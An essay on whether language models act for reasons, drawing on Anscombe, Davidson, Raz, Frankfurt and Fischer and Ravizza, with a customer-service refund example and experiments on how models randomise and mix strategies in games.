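# Choice and reasons in language models: when a model's behaviour counts as acting for a reason

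## What is it to choose for a reason, and how does a language model arrive at an answer?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies build chat assistants and automated clerks from these models, and the text they produce often expresses a choice, such as whether to approve a request or which product to recommend. If someone asks why the model made that choice, it gives a reason, usually a sensible one. But if asked the original question again from scratch, it may choose the other option and give a sensible reason for that too. Philosophers have long argued over what separates acting for a reason from behaving in a way that a reason happens to fit. With language models, researchers can study this distinction experimentally by repeating a choice hundreds of times and changing one fact between repetitions.

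Suppose a shop uses a customer-service model to handle refunds. A customer asks for a refund after the deadline and mentions a stay in hospital. The shop's instructions neither require nor forbid a refund in this case. Someone gives the model the same prompt (all the text the model receives) 100 times, with no memory carried from one time to the next. Each complete answer is a run. In 70 runs the model grants the refund and cites the hospital stay, and in the other 30 it declines. Its choice rate for the refund, the share of runs in which it takes that option, is 70 per cent. The hospital stay is a good reason for leniency, but it is much harder to establish whether it was the model's reason for granting the refund.

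### Reasons that favour an act and reasons that move an agent

A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something. Most normative reasons can be outweighed by others. For example, the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, but the fact that it will embarrass someone at the table is a reason to keep quiet. In the refund case, the illness is a reason to give the refund and the deadline is a reason to refuse it. A motivating reason is the consideration that an agent actually acts on.

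The two often coincide, but they can come apart, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* brings out. A tax on sugary drinks will help to reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for a government to impose one. A government might impose it for that reason. It might also impose it because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. The second government does what the good reason supports, and does it for something else. If its ministers then talk to the press about child obesity, they offer a rationalisation in the everyday sense: a reason that makes the act look good and did not produce it. (Some philosophers use "rationalization" for any explanation of an act by the agent's reasons, honest ones included, which causes a good deal of confusion.)

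A motivating reason can be false. Othello kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. She has not, so nothing favours the killing, but her supposed infidelity still moves him. The customer in the refund case might likewise have made up the hospital stay. Some philosophers hold that only facts can supply a normative reason, so a lie supplies none, while others hold that what an agent reasonably believes can supply one. On either view, the supposed stay could have motivated the decision.

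Some true explanations of an act cite no motivating reason. Perhaps the refund came from a habit the model acquired because the company that trained it rewarded accommodating answers. That habit would not be a consideration the model acted on. For language models, it is therefore useful to have a neutral term, "stated reason", for the reason a model gives for its choice, whether or not that reason had any influence.

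### Anscombe's question and Davidson's cause

The obvious way to learn someone's motivating reason is to ask why they acted, and an influential theory of action starts from that question. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. She saw that this definition risks being circular, since nobody can identify that sense of "Why?" without some understanding of what a reason for acting is.

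An answer to the question "Why?" can give a cause of what someone did without giving a reason for doing it. In one of Anscombe's examples, included in the University of Notre Dame's extracts, *Anscombe’s Intention*, someone knocks a cup off a table and explains that a face seemed to appear at the window and made them jump. This explains what caused the movement, but the person had no reason for knocking the cup over. We can't separate the two by saying that causes lie in the past while reasons look ahead, because "He killed my father" names a past event and is a reason for revenge.

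Anscombe tried to explain the question "Why?" without circularity by describing cases in which it does not apply, namely those where the agent did not know they were doing the thing or the movement was involuntary. What the agent knows depends on how the action is described. A man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it belongs to Smith, in which case the question applies to his sawing a plank but not to his sawing Smith's plank. The question still applies when the answer is "for no particular reason", but Anscombe added that if nobody ever gave any other answer, neither the question nor intentional action would exist.

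A language model easily passes a crude version of Anscombe's test, since it will produce a fitting answer to almost any "Why?", and this is a reason to read the test more carefully. Anscombe did not treat the agent's words as proof. She remarked that "I was not aware I was doing that" may be a lie. She also imagined a man who knowingly pumps poisoned water into a house and claims that he was only doing his job, and she asked whether anyone can determine their own intentions just by saying what they are. Her question identifies behaviour for which it makes sense to look for a reason, but it does not settle whether the reason given is the real one. Experiments on language models give specific grounds for doubting that the reasons they give are the real ones.

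In a 1963 paper, Donald Davidson distinguished having a reason from acting on it. He analysed the reason for which someone acts, the "primary reason", as a desire for some end paired with a belief that the act will serve it, and he claimed that this pair must also cause the act. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* shows why. Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes that Gus will give him one. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it, but that isn't why he goes. Each pair makes the trip sensible, so Davidson needs something more to explain why Larry went for the haircut and not for the soda. His explanation is that the first pair caused the trip and the second did not. Philosophers who deny that reasons are causes must explain the difference another way, a demand known as Davidson's Challenge.

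For someone to act for a reason, it is not enough that the reason causes the act. Davidson himself gave the example of a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. This thought so unnerves him that his hands slacken. His desire and belief have caused the very movement that would satisfy his desire, but he did not choose to let go. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The reason must therefore cause the act "in the right way", and there is no generally accepted account of what that way is. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, defends Davidson's view that trying to specify it is hopeless.

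Something similar could happen in the refund case. Suppose the word "hospital" leads the model to write warm, apologetic prose, and that in its training text such prose usually ends with the request being granted. The hospital stay would then have caused the refund, but no one would say the model had weighed it.

Some philosophers are less pessimistic than Davidson and propose testing whether the behaviour is sensitive to circumstances in the way a deliberate act would be. The climber's behaviour is not, because his hands would have slackened in the same way if the rope had been stickier or if he had noticed a safety latch fastened at his hips. Philosophers who reject causal accounts have reached a related idea. Suppose Mary eats asparagus that is both healthy and delicious. If she would have left it had it been unhealthy, but would have eaten it had it been bland, then her reason was health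 and not taste. Both groups look at what the agent would have done had things been different, which is the idea behind reasons-responsiveness. This approach is useful for language models because, although it is disputed whether a model has desires or beliefs, anyone with access to it can delete the hospital stay from the message and run it again.

### Choosing when reasons do not settle the matter

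The philosopher Joseph Raz held that people normally find reasons for several of their options, but no strongest reason for any one of them. Bridges (2023), in *Beyond ‘Rationalism’*, contrasts this with a "rationalist" picture, on which a person's reasons explain an act only if the person believed they favoured it over every alternative. Raz rejected that picture and concluded that reasons explain a choice only in part. He attributed the rest to the will, a capacity to choose within the limits reason sets.

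Bridges agrees with Raz about the normal case but disputes the conclusion. Suppose a woman says that she drove downtown to get a haircut. This explains the drive. Why she drove instead of taking the train is a separate question, which may have an answer (the new timetable is useless) or none. On Bridges's view, her explanation can be perfectly good even if it leaves that question open. He wants to drop the assumption, shared by Raz and the rationalist, that explaining why someone did one thing always means also explaining why they did not do another.

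Choices that instructions leave open matter most for the question of agency. A choice is volitional if no instruction dictates it and the chooser settles it by weighing the open options. The refund case is constructed to meet the first condition. People disagree about whether it meets the second, which requires that something in the model weighs the illness against the deadline and that this weighing settles the result.

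Whether a language model acts for reasons matters because it bears on whether the model is an agent. On the standard conception, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* sets it out, an agent is a being that can act intentionally, and for Anscombe and Davidson (at least in his early work), to act intentionally is to act for a reason. Evidence that something acts for reasons would then be evidence that it is an agent. Giving reasons in words became a natural sign of acting for reasons, since people can say why they did what they did. Davidson later held that only humans have the relevant beliefs and desires, because having them requires competence in a language. A program that writes fluent prose raises a problem for that argument. Either the program lacks the competence Davidson had in mind, or such competence is weaker evidence of beliefs and desires than he supposed.

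Other philosophers tie agency less closely to reasons. Some place it in a power to initiate an act, which a person may exercise spontaneously and for no reason. Some find a simpler kind of agency in organisms that have no mental representations. Choosing may also be a mark of agency in its own right. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, describe agents as systems that things can be "up to". It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. They contrast this with the usage in computer science, where "agent" covers systems that sense their surroundings and act on them. An electric door also interacts with its surroundings, but nobody thinks that the opening is up to the door. A company that sells its product as an "AI agent" is so far claiming only that it is an agent in the computer science sense.

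### How a language model arrives at an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At its core is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by training, first on predicting the next token in huge quantities of text and then on examples and ratings of good answers. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula named softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

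*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *p*ᵢ is the probability of drawing that token. The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to one. *T* is the temperature, which controls how random the draw is. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores and a high one reduces them.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, "Yes" and "No", and "Yes" scores 0.85 points higher. At a temperature of 1, the odds of "Yes" are exp(0.85) to 1, or about 2.3 to 1, which is a probability of about 70 per cent. The probability rises to about 85 per cent at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to about 60 per cent at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks "Yes" almost every time. Whoever sets the temperature can therefore change how often the model answers "Yes" without changing the scores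 or anything else the network has computed about illness or deadlines.

The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer. The network produces the same scores for the same text, apart from small numerical differences between runs, so answers to the same prompt differ mainly because the draws differ.

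A real answer takes dozens or hundreds of draws, and an early draw can influence all the later ones. A reply that opens with "Unfortunately" will seldom end in a refund, because every later score depends on a text that now contains that word. Stated reasons also depend on the text before them. If the model writes that it grants the refund before it mentions the hospital, the sentence about the hospital continues a text that already contains the decision.

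Many models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They produce it the same way they produce the answer, by repeatedly scoring possible next tokens and drawing one. The answer depends on the text before it, including the chain of thought, so the chain of thought can affect the outcome. It also varies between runs. For example, the reasoning may focus on the customer's illness in one run and on the wording of the deadline in another.

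The customer deals with a deployed model, which consists of the network, a system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before the customer's message), the sampling settings, any tools, such as a link to the shop's order records, and occasional updates that replace some of these parts. Whether the model grants the refund depends on all of them. If the system prompt contained the line "always make exceptions for illness", the hospital stay would still affect the result, but the model would be following an instruction, so the refund would not be a volitional choice.

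### The seventy and the thirty

The refund case raises two separate questions. The first is why the model grants the refund 70 times in 100. The hospital stay may count, somewhere in the computation, as a consideration in the customer's favour. It may instead affect the decision by a deviant route, through tone. Or it may have no effect, and the model would grant 70 refunds in 100 to a polite customer who had simply forgotten the date. The model's courteous sentence about the hospital is compatible with all three explanations, just as the cream soda would have made perfect sense of Larry's trip even though it was not why he went.

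Every run started from the same prompt, with the same illness and deadline, so the hospital stay cannot by itself explain why 70 runs ended in a grant and 30 in a refusal. The difference comes from the random draws. They may change the outcome through an unlucky first word, or through a chain of thought that gives the illness more space in one run than in another. Raz would look to the will to explain the difference, but the draws come from a random-number generator, which is a poor candidate for a will.

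The 70 refunds may still have been granted for a reason. If Bridges is right, the hospital stay could be the reason for all 70, even though only chance separates them from the 30 refusals, just as the haircut explains the drive whether or not anything explains why the driver didn't take the train. On the rationalist view, the 70 refunds lacked a reason, because nothing in the model's input favoured granting a refund more in those runs than in the others.

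## Does variation between runs show that a model chooses?

A vending machine gives the same drink whenever someone presses the same button, and nobody thinks that it chose the drink. By contrast, the customer-service model grants the refund in 70 runs and declines it in 30, all with the same prompt. Many people regard the ability to do otherwise in the same circumstances as a mark of free choice, so they may take this variation as evidence that the model chooses. Some psychologists also count variability as a mark of voluntary action, but only under a condition that unpredictability alone does not meet.

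### Variability that serves a purpose

Voluntary acts have two features that are hard to combine. They serve the agent's purposes, so anyone who knows those purposes should be able to predict them, and yet observers often can't. Neuringer and Jensen (2010), in *Operant Variability and Voluntary Action*, proposed that animals and people adjust how variable their behaviour is according to what the variability earns them. ("Operant" is the psychologists' word for behaviour that its own consequences shape.)

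Much of their evidence comes from animals. In one experiment, pigeons pecked a left and a right key eight times per trial and got food only if the sequence differed from each of their previous five. Their sequences became highly variable. Irregular feeding can itself make animals vary their behaviour, so to test for this the experimenters then fed the birds on the same irregular schedule whatever they pecked. The birds drifted back to pecking one key repeatedly. Pigeons also learned to repeat a fixed sequence under blue lights and to vary their sequences under red ones, and when the experimenters swapped the colours, the birds reversed their behaviour.

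Neuringer and Jensen also tested what makes behaviour look voluntary to people. With Paul Piff, they showed participants dots on a screen, each representing a player who chose again and again among three gambles. A dot moved in one of three directions to show its choice and changed colour when it won. The players all followed one rule, in which the probability of choosing gamble *i* depends on *R*ᵢ, the number of wins that gamble has brought so far:

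*p*ᵢ = *R*ᵢˢ / Σⱼ *R*ⱼˢ

The players differed only in the exponent *s*. Suppose the three gambles have brought a player 50, 30 and 20 wins. If *s* = 1, the player chooses them with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, in proportion to its wins. If *s* = 0.4, the probabilities are about 40, 32 and 28 per cent, so the player is harder to predict and responds less to past wins. If *s* is above 1, the player tends to fixate on the most successful gamble.

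Participants rated the matching player as most like a human making voluntary choices. The experimenters told other participants that some dots replayed real people's choices, and these participants most often identified the matching player as the human. The experimenters then ruled out simpler explanations. A player given the location of each upcoming win won far more often but looked less voluntary. A player that matched its winnings in a fixed, repeating order also looked less voluntary, although it won exactly as often as the random matcher. When the experimenters hid the wins, however, participants rated the least predictable players highest.

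This last result suggests a reason to distrust first impressions of language models. People tend to interpret unpredictability as choice when they can see that behaviour varies but can't see whether the variation helps. Someone who regenerates a chatbot's answer a few times is in that position.

The study measured how voluntary behaviour looked, which may differ from how voluntary it was. Neuringer and Jensen raise this objection themselves, noting that people would also agree on what Santa Claus looks like. They reply that "voluntary" names a pattern of behaviour, and that there is no need to look for a mental event behind it. This reply will not satisfy anyone who thinks that acting voluntarily requires acting for a reason, since a pigeon might meet Neuringer and Jensen's standard without having a reason in the sense that interested Anscombe and Davidson.

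Hills (2019), in *Neurocognitive free will*, argues that free will requires more than useful variability. He thinks variability is useful for exploring when no good solution is known and for outwitting an adversary. Even a bacterium varies its behaviour usefully, swimming straight on while conditions improve and tumbling in a random direction when they get worse. To have free will, an agent must also tune its variability to its goals, deliberate by searching among alternatives, and have a conscious self that takes part in generating and choosing them. Hills considers the origin of the noise less important than what increases or decreases it. He argues that effortful conscious control helps regulate it in people, because people who try to produce random numbers become more predictable when a second task competes for their attention.

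The refund case does not meet even the behavioural standard. The variation serves no evident purpose, and the shop has good reason to treat customers in the same position alike. The operator can also increase or reduce the variation by changing the temperature. But the network partly determines how much its answers vary. It gives nearly all the probability to one word when asked for the capital of France, and spreads it over many when asked for a cat's name. Experiments could therefore test whether a model's answers vary more when variation is useful.

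### Replaying the choice

The best-known argument against finding freedom in variation comes from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, in *Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2000). Suppose Alice is torn between lying and telling the truth, and she tells the truth, although the whole past and the laws of nature allowed her to do either. Now suppose God returns the universe a thousand times to exactly the state it was in just before she decided, and each time lets it run forward again. Alice sometimes lies and sometimes tells the truth, and as the replays accumulate, the share of truthful ones settles around some figure, say a half.

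Someone watching would conclude that the next replay has an even chance of going either way, and that nothing about Alice beforehand settles the outcome. The original decision began from the same state as every replay, so it was also a matter of chance. Van Inwagen concludes that such an undetermined decision was not up to Alice. He also thought that determinism rules out freedom, but he did not infer that nobody is free, so he called free will a mystery.

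Libertarians about free will believe that people act freely and that free acts are undetermined. Their main reply is that an undetermined outcome can still be the agent's own doing. Robert Kane's example is a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting who sees someone being attacked. She is trying both to make herself stop and help and to make herself go on. Whichever effort succeeds, she will have done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons. Kane compares her to a man who swings his arm at a glass table. If the glass breaks, the man has broken it, even if it was a matter of chance whether it would break.

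Critics answer that Kane still hasn't explained why the woman helps in one replay and walks on in the next. Bridges would reply that an explanation of what she did can be good without explaining that difference.

Although nobody can replay Alice's decision, anyone with access to a model can give it the same prompt 1,000 times. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini models in much this way in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*. In 1,024 independent calls, they told a model that it was a security patrol agent and had to pick one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked server C in 70 per cent of the calls and server B in almost all the rest. Nothing in the prompt explains why one call produced C and another produced B.

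The comparison with Alice fails in two places. First, God resets the whole universe, whereas the experimenter resets only the prompt. Second, the random-number generator belongs to a sampling step that Gu and colleagues describe as "external to the model". The generator is usually a deterministic procedure that turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence that looks random. If an engineer restores both the seed and the prompt, and the hardware and software do the arithmetic identically, the model will write exactly the same answer in all 1,000 replays. The 70/30 split in the refund case therefore need not involve the kind of indeterminism van Inwagen had in mind, and may show only that something besides the prompt affects the answer.

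The other difference is that libertarians place the undetermined event inside the agent's deliberation. Kane's reply depends on this, because the businesswoman herself is making both efforts. A random-number generator makes no effort to grant or refuse a refund, and it would produce the same numbers if the network were writing a recipe. But the network determines how those numbers affect the output. If it gives "Yes" a probability of 99 per cent, almost any draw will produce "Yes".

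In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Keshet (2026) argues that "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". On Keshet's account, free will requires responding to reasons and owning one's actions, and does not depend on indeterminism. Neither requirement is met just because a program gives different outputs for the same input. This is a good answer to anyone who infers choice from variation alone, since a roulette wheel's results also vary.

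But it doesn't show that a system that samples cannot choose. Setting the temperature to zero removes the variation but leaves the network's scoring unchanged, so it doesn't affect whether the model weighs illness against lateness. Human decisions also depend on noisy processes. Hills mentions the random opening and closing of ion channels in nerve cells and the probabilistic release of chemical signals between them. If such noise ruled out choice, people would not choose either. Keshet's argument that models cannot be responsible agents relies on further premises, chiefly that they cannot commit themselves to what they do.

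### Picking among options that reasons leave open

If noise can be part of choosing, it matters what the noise determines. In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser considered a shopper who wants a tin of soup and faces a shelf of identical tins. She takes a tin for a reason, but she has no reason to take that one instead of the one beside it. They called this "picking" and kept the word "choosing" for selections that a person's preferences determine. Picking is not irrational, since a shopper who refused to do it would go home without soup.

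Raz's claim that reasons usually support several options covers more than ties of this sort. Someone deciding between a career in law and one in music may have strong reasons for each without thinking them equally good. We can distinguish such a case from a tie by slightly improving one option. A penny off one tin gives the shopper a reason to take it, but a slightly higher salary for the lawyer will probably not settle the choice of career.

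The rationalist objects that if reasons do not pick out one option, agents will find their own choices mysterious, as though the choices merely happened to them. Raz answered by appealing to the will. Bridges reports that Raz thought the will might work through attachments that reason permits but does not require, such as a love of music.

Ruth Chang thinks that this leaves out agents' ability to create reasons by an act of will. In *What is it to be a Rational Agent?*, Chang (2021) writes that most philosophers assume all of a person's reasons come from the world or from that person's desires. Suppose someone who is good with numbers is considering accountancy. Their talent may already count in favour of the career, because accountancy is a valuable thing for such a person to do. On Chang's view, they can also will that it count, and so give themselves a further reason. They cannot do this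 by choosing what to desire, because nobody controls their desires directly. Most people could not make themselves want a saucer of mud for its own sake, even for a million dollars. Chang acknowledges the worries that created reasons would be arbitrary or that people could use them to justify murder, and she answers them in other work.

In the refund case, the split could arise in at least three ways. The illness and the deadline might count equally, so that the model in effect picks. The illness might count for slightly more, but random sampling sometimes tips the result the other way. Or the model might have no settled policy on deadlines, and in its chain of thought it might treat the deadline as a firm rule in some runs and as a guideline with exceptions for hardship in others. The decision would then look easy within any one run, even though the results differ between runs.

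We cannot tell from the choice rate which of these is happening. A tie can produce an uneven split, as when Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices split 70/30 on a prompt that gave it no reason to favour any server. A tie can also produce no variation. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave models a game in which one version made the two options equally attractive. Google's Gemma 4 took whichever option came first in the prompt in all 1,440 runs. Its overall rate for each option was exactly 50 per cent, but only because Foster had listed each one first in half the runs.

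Raz's and Chang's proposals only partly fit the model. If training has given it a steady leaning towards leniency, that leaning is a little like one of Raz's attachments, but a draw from a random number generator is not. On Chang's view, if a chain of thought included the sentence "I will put the customer's health first" and the rest of the answer followed from it, that sentence might function partly as a created reason. But the model has no access to that sentence in the next run, and may put the deadline first. A person who decided from scratch each time, and went the other way in 30 cases out of 100, would hardly count as committed.

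### Varying one's choices for a reason

Sometimes there is a good reason to vary. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same moment. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player who always shows heads will lose to anyone who notices, and in the standard game the only safe plan is to show each side half the time, at random, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. The player has a reason to randomise but no reason to show heads on any particular turn. Neuringer and Jensen mention submarine captains in the Second World War who rolled dice to decide how sharply to turn, so that the enemy could not predict their course. The captains chose to roll the dice for that reason, even though the dice determined the angle.

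Games like this can test whether models vary more when they have a reason to. Foster used a lopsided version of matching pennies. The row player chooses Top or Bottom and the column player chooses Left or Right. Top with Left and Bottom with Right both count as matches. The column player earns 1 unit for a match and 2 for a mismatch. The row player earns 1 for a mismatch, 2 for Bottom with Right and *k* for Top with Left, where *k* is 2, 4 or 8.

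In equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so the row player must make Left and Right equally good for the column player. If the row player plays Top with probability *p*, the column player expects *p* + 2(1 − *p*) from Left and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from Right. These are equal only when *p* is one half, whatever the value of *k*. By the same reasoning, the column player should play Left with probability 1/*k*. In equilibrium, a bigger prize for Top therefore gives the column player a reason to play Left less often, but gives the row player no reason to play Top more often.

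Foster tested six models: Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When *k* was 8 and the models reasoned in writing, they played Top as the row player in 95 to 99.7 per cent of runs. In the original experiment, 96 per cent of the human subjects also made the mistake of playing Top. The models' written reasoning often contained the right answer. In all 16 of the Gemma 4 replies that Foster sampled and read, the model worked out the equilibrium mixture and then argued for a single move. In one, it noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then wrote "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

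Models also fail when told what mixture of answers to produce. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. When asked for "1" 49 per cent of the time, the models answered "0" almost every time. Raising the temperature of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the maximum made essentially no difference. In a more realistic task, the models had to assign a fragment of genetic material to one of two genes so that the overall totals would be correct. All five models concluded that they should answer "A" 40 per cent of the time, but they almost never gave that answer.

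The bias lies in the model's probabilities, since the number generator draws fairly from whatever probabilities it receives. Gu and colleagues asked models for a random digit, with no written reasoning, and examined the probabilities before any draw. OLMo3-7B-Think gave 69 per cent of the probability to a single digit. The base version of the same model, which had learned only to predict text, gave no digit more than 14 per cent. Later training therefore seems to have made the model much less able to vary evenly. Yang and Zhang suspect the cause is training that rewards correct answers to questions with only one right answer. If they are right, the models resemble the pigeons that got food for repeating themselves. However, *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models produce nearly uniform four-digit PINs, and that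 several toss a coin almost fairly in one language but are badly biased in another.

Models match prescribed probabilities much more closely when they have access to a random-number tool. Foster offered them one that returns a number between 0 and 1 and let them decide whether and how to use it. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the probabilities Foster prescribed and the models' choice rates. The last column gives the gap that perfect randomising would still have shown because the number of runs was limited.

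| Model | Without the tool | With the tool | Perfect randomising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | about 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | about 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | about 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 | 0.9 | about 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 | about 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | about 1.3 |

The models differed in the game, where nobody told them to randomise. Haiku used the tool in nearly every decision and came close to equilibrium play. Gemma 4 used it in 98 per cent of decisions when *k* was 2 but in only 7 per cent when *k* was 4 or 8, although equilibrium play requires a mixture of moves at all three values. Its use of the tool responded to the payoffs, but it rarely used the tool at the two higher values, where its opponent could still exploit a predictable move. Foster estimated that an opponent who had learned the models' habits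 could earn about 4 to 14 per cent more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six, even with the tool available. For Haiku and Luna, any such gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

Poor randomising is weak evidence that models don't choose, because people are bad at it too. Neuringer and Jensen report that when people are simply asked to respond at random, they produce sequences that statistical tests easily distinguish from chance. Students learned to pass ten such tests at once, but only after detailed feedback on tens of thousands of responses. Foster's models got no feedback and began every game in a fresh conversation.

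Of these experiments, Haiku's use of the tool comes closest to showing a model varying its behaviour because that is useful. It does not yet show the pattern Neuringer and Jensen describe, in which variability also falls when it stops being useful. Every version of Foster's game called for a mixture of moves, so a model that used the tool out of habit would have done as well as one that understood why it helped. Adding games with a single best move would distinguish the two, much as the blue and red lights did for the pigeons.

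## What must change, and what must stay the same, if a choice responds to a reason?

We can measure how often the model grants a refund by repeating the same request, but to learn whether the hospital stay affects its decisions, we have to change the facts and see whether the decisions change too. This is a test of reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ, in a pattern that makes sense. The best-known account comes from Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter that first appeared in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. They wanted to know what kind of control makes people morally responsible for their actions. Their account is useful even to someone who doubts that a model could be responsible for anything, because it specifies what a test should change and what it should keep the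 same.

### When the outcome could not have been different

People often assume the Principle of Alternative Possibilities, which holds that someone is responsible for an act only if they could have done something else. The principle seems to lie behind everyday excuses such as "I had no choice" and "I couldn't help it", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) points out. Frankfurt's *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility* (1969) attacked it with an example that *Frankfurt-Style Cases and the Significance of the First Impression* (2009) retells. Black wants Jones to perform a certain act and will go to considerable lengths to get his way, but he prefers not to reveal his intentions. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, ready to step in if Jones is going to decide on anything else. Jones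 decides, for his own reasons, to do what Black wants, so Black never intervenes.

Jones could not have done otherwise, because Black would have intervened to prevent it. But Black played no part in what Jones actually did. Frankfurt concluded that circumstances can make an act unavoidable without bringing it about, and that in such circumstances the person may well be responsible for it.

Philosophers still dispute this conclusion. Copp (1997), in *Defending the principle of alternate possibilities*, argues that the example fails if the principle is about blame. He relies on the maxim that "ought" implies "can". Roughly, if Jones deserves blame, then he ought to have acted differently, which implies that he could have. Even if Copp is right about blame, Frankfurt's example still shows something about reasons. Whatever moved Jones to act would have moved him in exactly the same way if Black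 had been absent.

The example therefore counts against testing whether someone acted for a reason by asking whether the outcome would have been different without it. Without his reason, Jones would still perform the act, because Black would make him. The same could happen in the refund case if the shop installed a second program that converted every refusal into a refund. All 100 customers would then get their money back, with or without the hospital stay in the message. An auditor who saw only the payments would conclude that the illness made no difference. But in 70 of the original runs, the customer-service model would approve the refund itself, just as it would without the second program. To learn what effect the illness had in those runs, the auditor must switch off the second program and then change the message.

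Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, makes a similar point with a car. A driver steers right and the car goes right. Unknown to the driver, a fault in the steering would have sent the car right whichever way the driver turned the wheel. The driver still guides the car, which Fischer calls "guidance control", but lacks the power to guide it anywhere else, which he calls "regulative control". He holds that responsibility requires only guidance control.

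He defines guidance control in terms of the mechanism that produced the act, meaning a kind of process such as ordinary deliberation. The mechanism has to be the agent's own and has to respond to reasons. To check whether it responds, we imagine the same mechanism operating when the reasons are different. In another of his examples, Matthew sees a child struggling in the sea, thinks quickly and jumps in. If he had considered walking on, overwhelming guilt would have driven him into the water anyway. But the guilt did not operate, so it belongs to a different mechanism, and what it would have done is irrelevant to whether Matthew's deliberation responds to reasons. Fischer applies the same rule to events outside the agent. He assumes that any event that would have triggered the outcome by another route, but did not occur, stays absent in the imagined case, so the auditor may switch off the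 second program.

Some philosophers find it odd to judge an act by what would have happened in circumstances other than those in which it took place. *Reasons Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* answers with David Lewis's view that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. On this view, knowing that an agent responds to reasons tells us something about how the act came about. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, likewise says that facts about other scenarios matter because they specify the dispositions of the process that actually produced the act. Similarly, the fact that a glass would have broken if dropped tells us something about the glass, even if nobody drops it.

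### Recognising a reason and reacting to it

The account divides responsiveness into two parts. Receptivity is the ability to recognise that a fact counts for or against doing something. Reactivity is the ability to turn that recognition into a choice and then into behaviour. A smoker who sees why he should stop and still lights another cigarette is receptive to the reason but has not reacted to it. A language model could show the same gap. Whenever a customer had been ill, it might write that the illness deserves sympathy, yet grant refunds just as often to customers who had not been ill.

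Fischer distinguishes three strengths of responsiveness. All of them hold fixed the kind of mechanism and the laws of nature.

A mechanism is *weakly* responsive if there is at least one possible scenario in which the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. It is *strongly* responsive if the agent would recognise any sufficient reason to do otherwise and would act on it. To test for strong responsiveness, we consider the scenarios in which the agent has such a reason and look at the one most like the actual situation. This standard is too demanding for moral responsibility, because weak-willed people fail it even when they control what they do. For example, someone may take a third slice of cake knowing that they shouldn't, and still be in control of taking it.

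The weak standard is too lenient. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, imagine someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. The buyer would have recognised a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it, but would not have recognised a price of $6 million as one. The sensible reaction to the $5 million price would be enough for weak responsiveness, but nobody could make sense of the buyer's pattern of recognition. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* gives a similar example of a shoplifter who meets the weak standard although he intuitively isn't responsible, and reports that Fischer and Ravizza call this the "problem of strange patterns".

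They settled on *moderate* responsiveness, which sets a stricter requirement for receptivity (recognising reasons) than for reactivity (acting on them). The agent must recognise sufficient reasons to do otherwise across a range of scenarios that form an understandable pattern, and some of these reasons must be moral. But the agent needs to act on such a reason in only one scenario. They defend this difference by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to all of them.

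Alfred Mele's example of Fred challenges this claim. Fred's fear of leaving his house has kept him indoors for ten years, and he misses his daughter's wedding because of it. He would have gone out if the house had been on fire, so he reacts to at least one reason. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept that Fred is morally responsible for staying in, but they would not be inclined to blame him. They insist that he differs from someone with a truly irresistible urge, and suggest that needing such a drastic incentive could help determine how much blame a person deserves.

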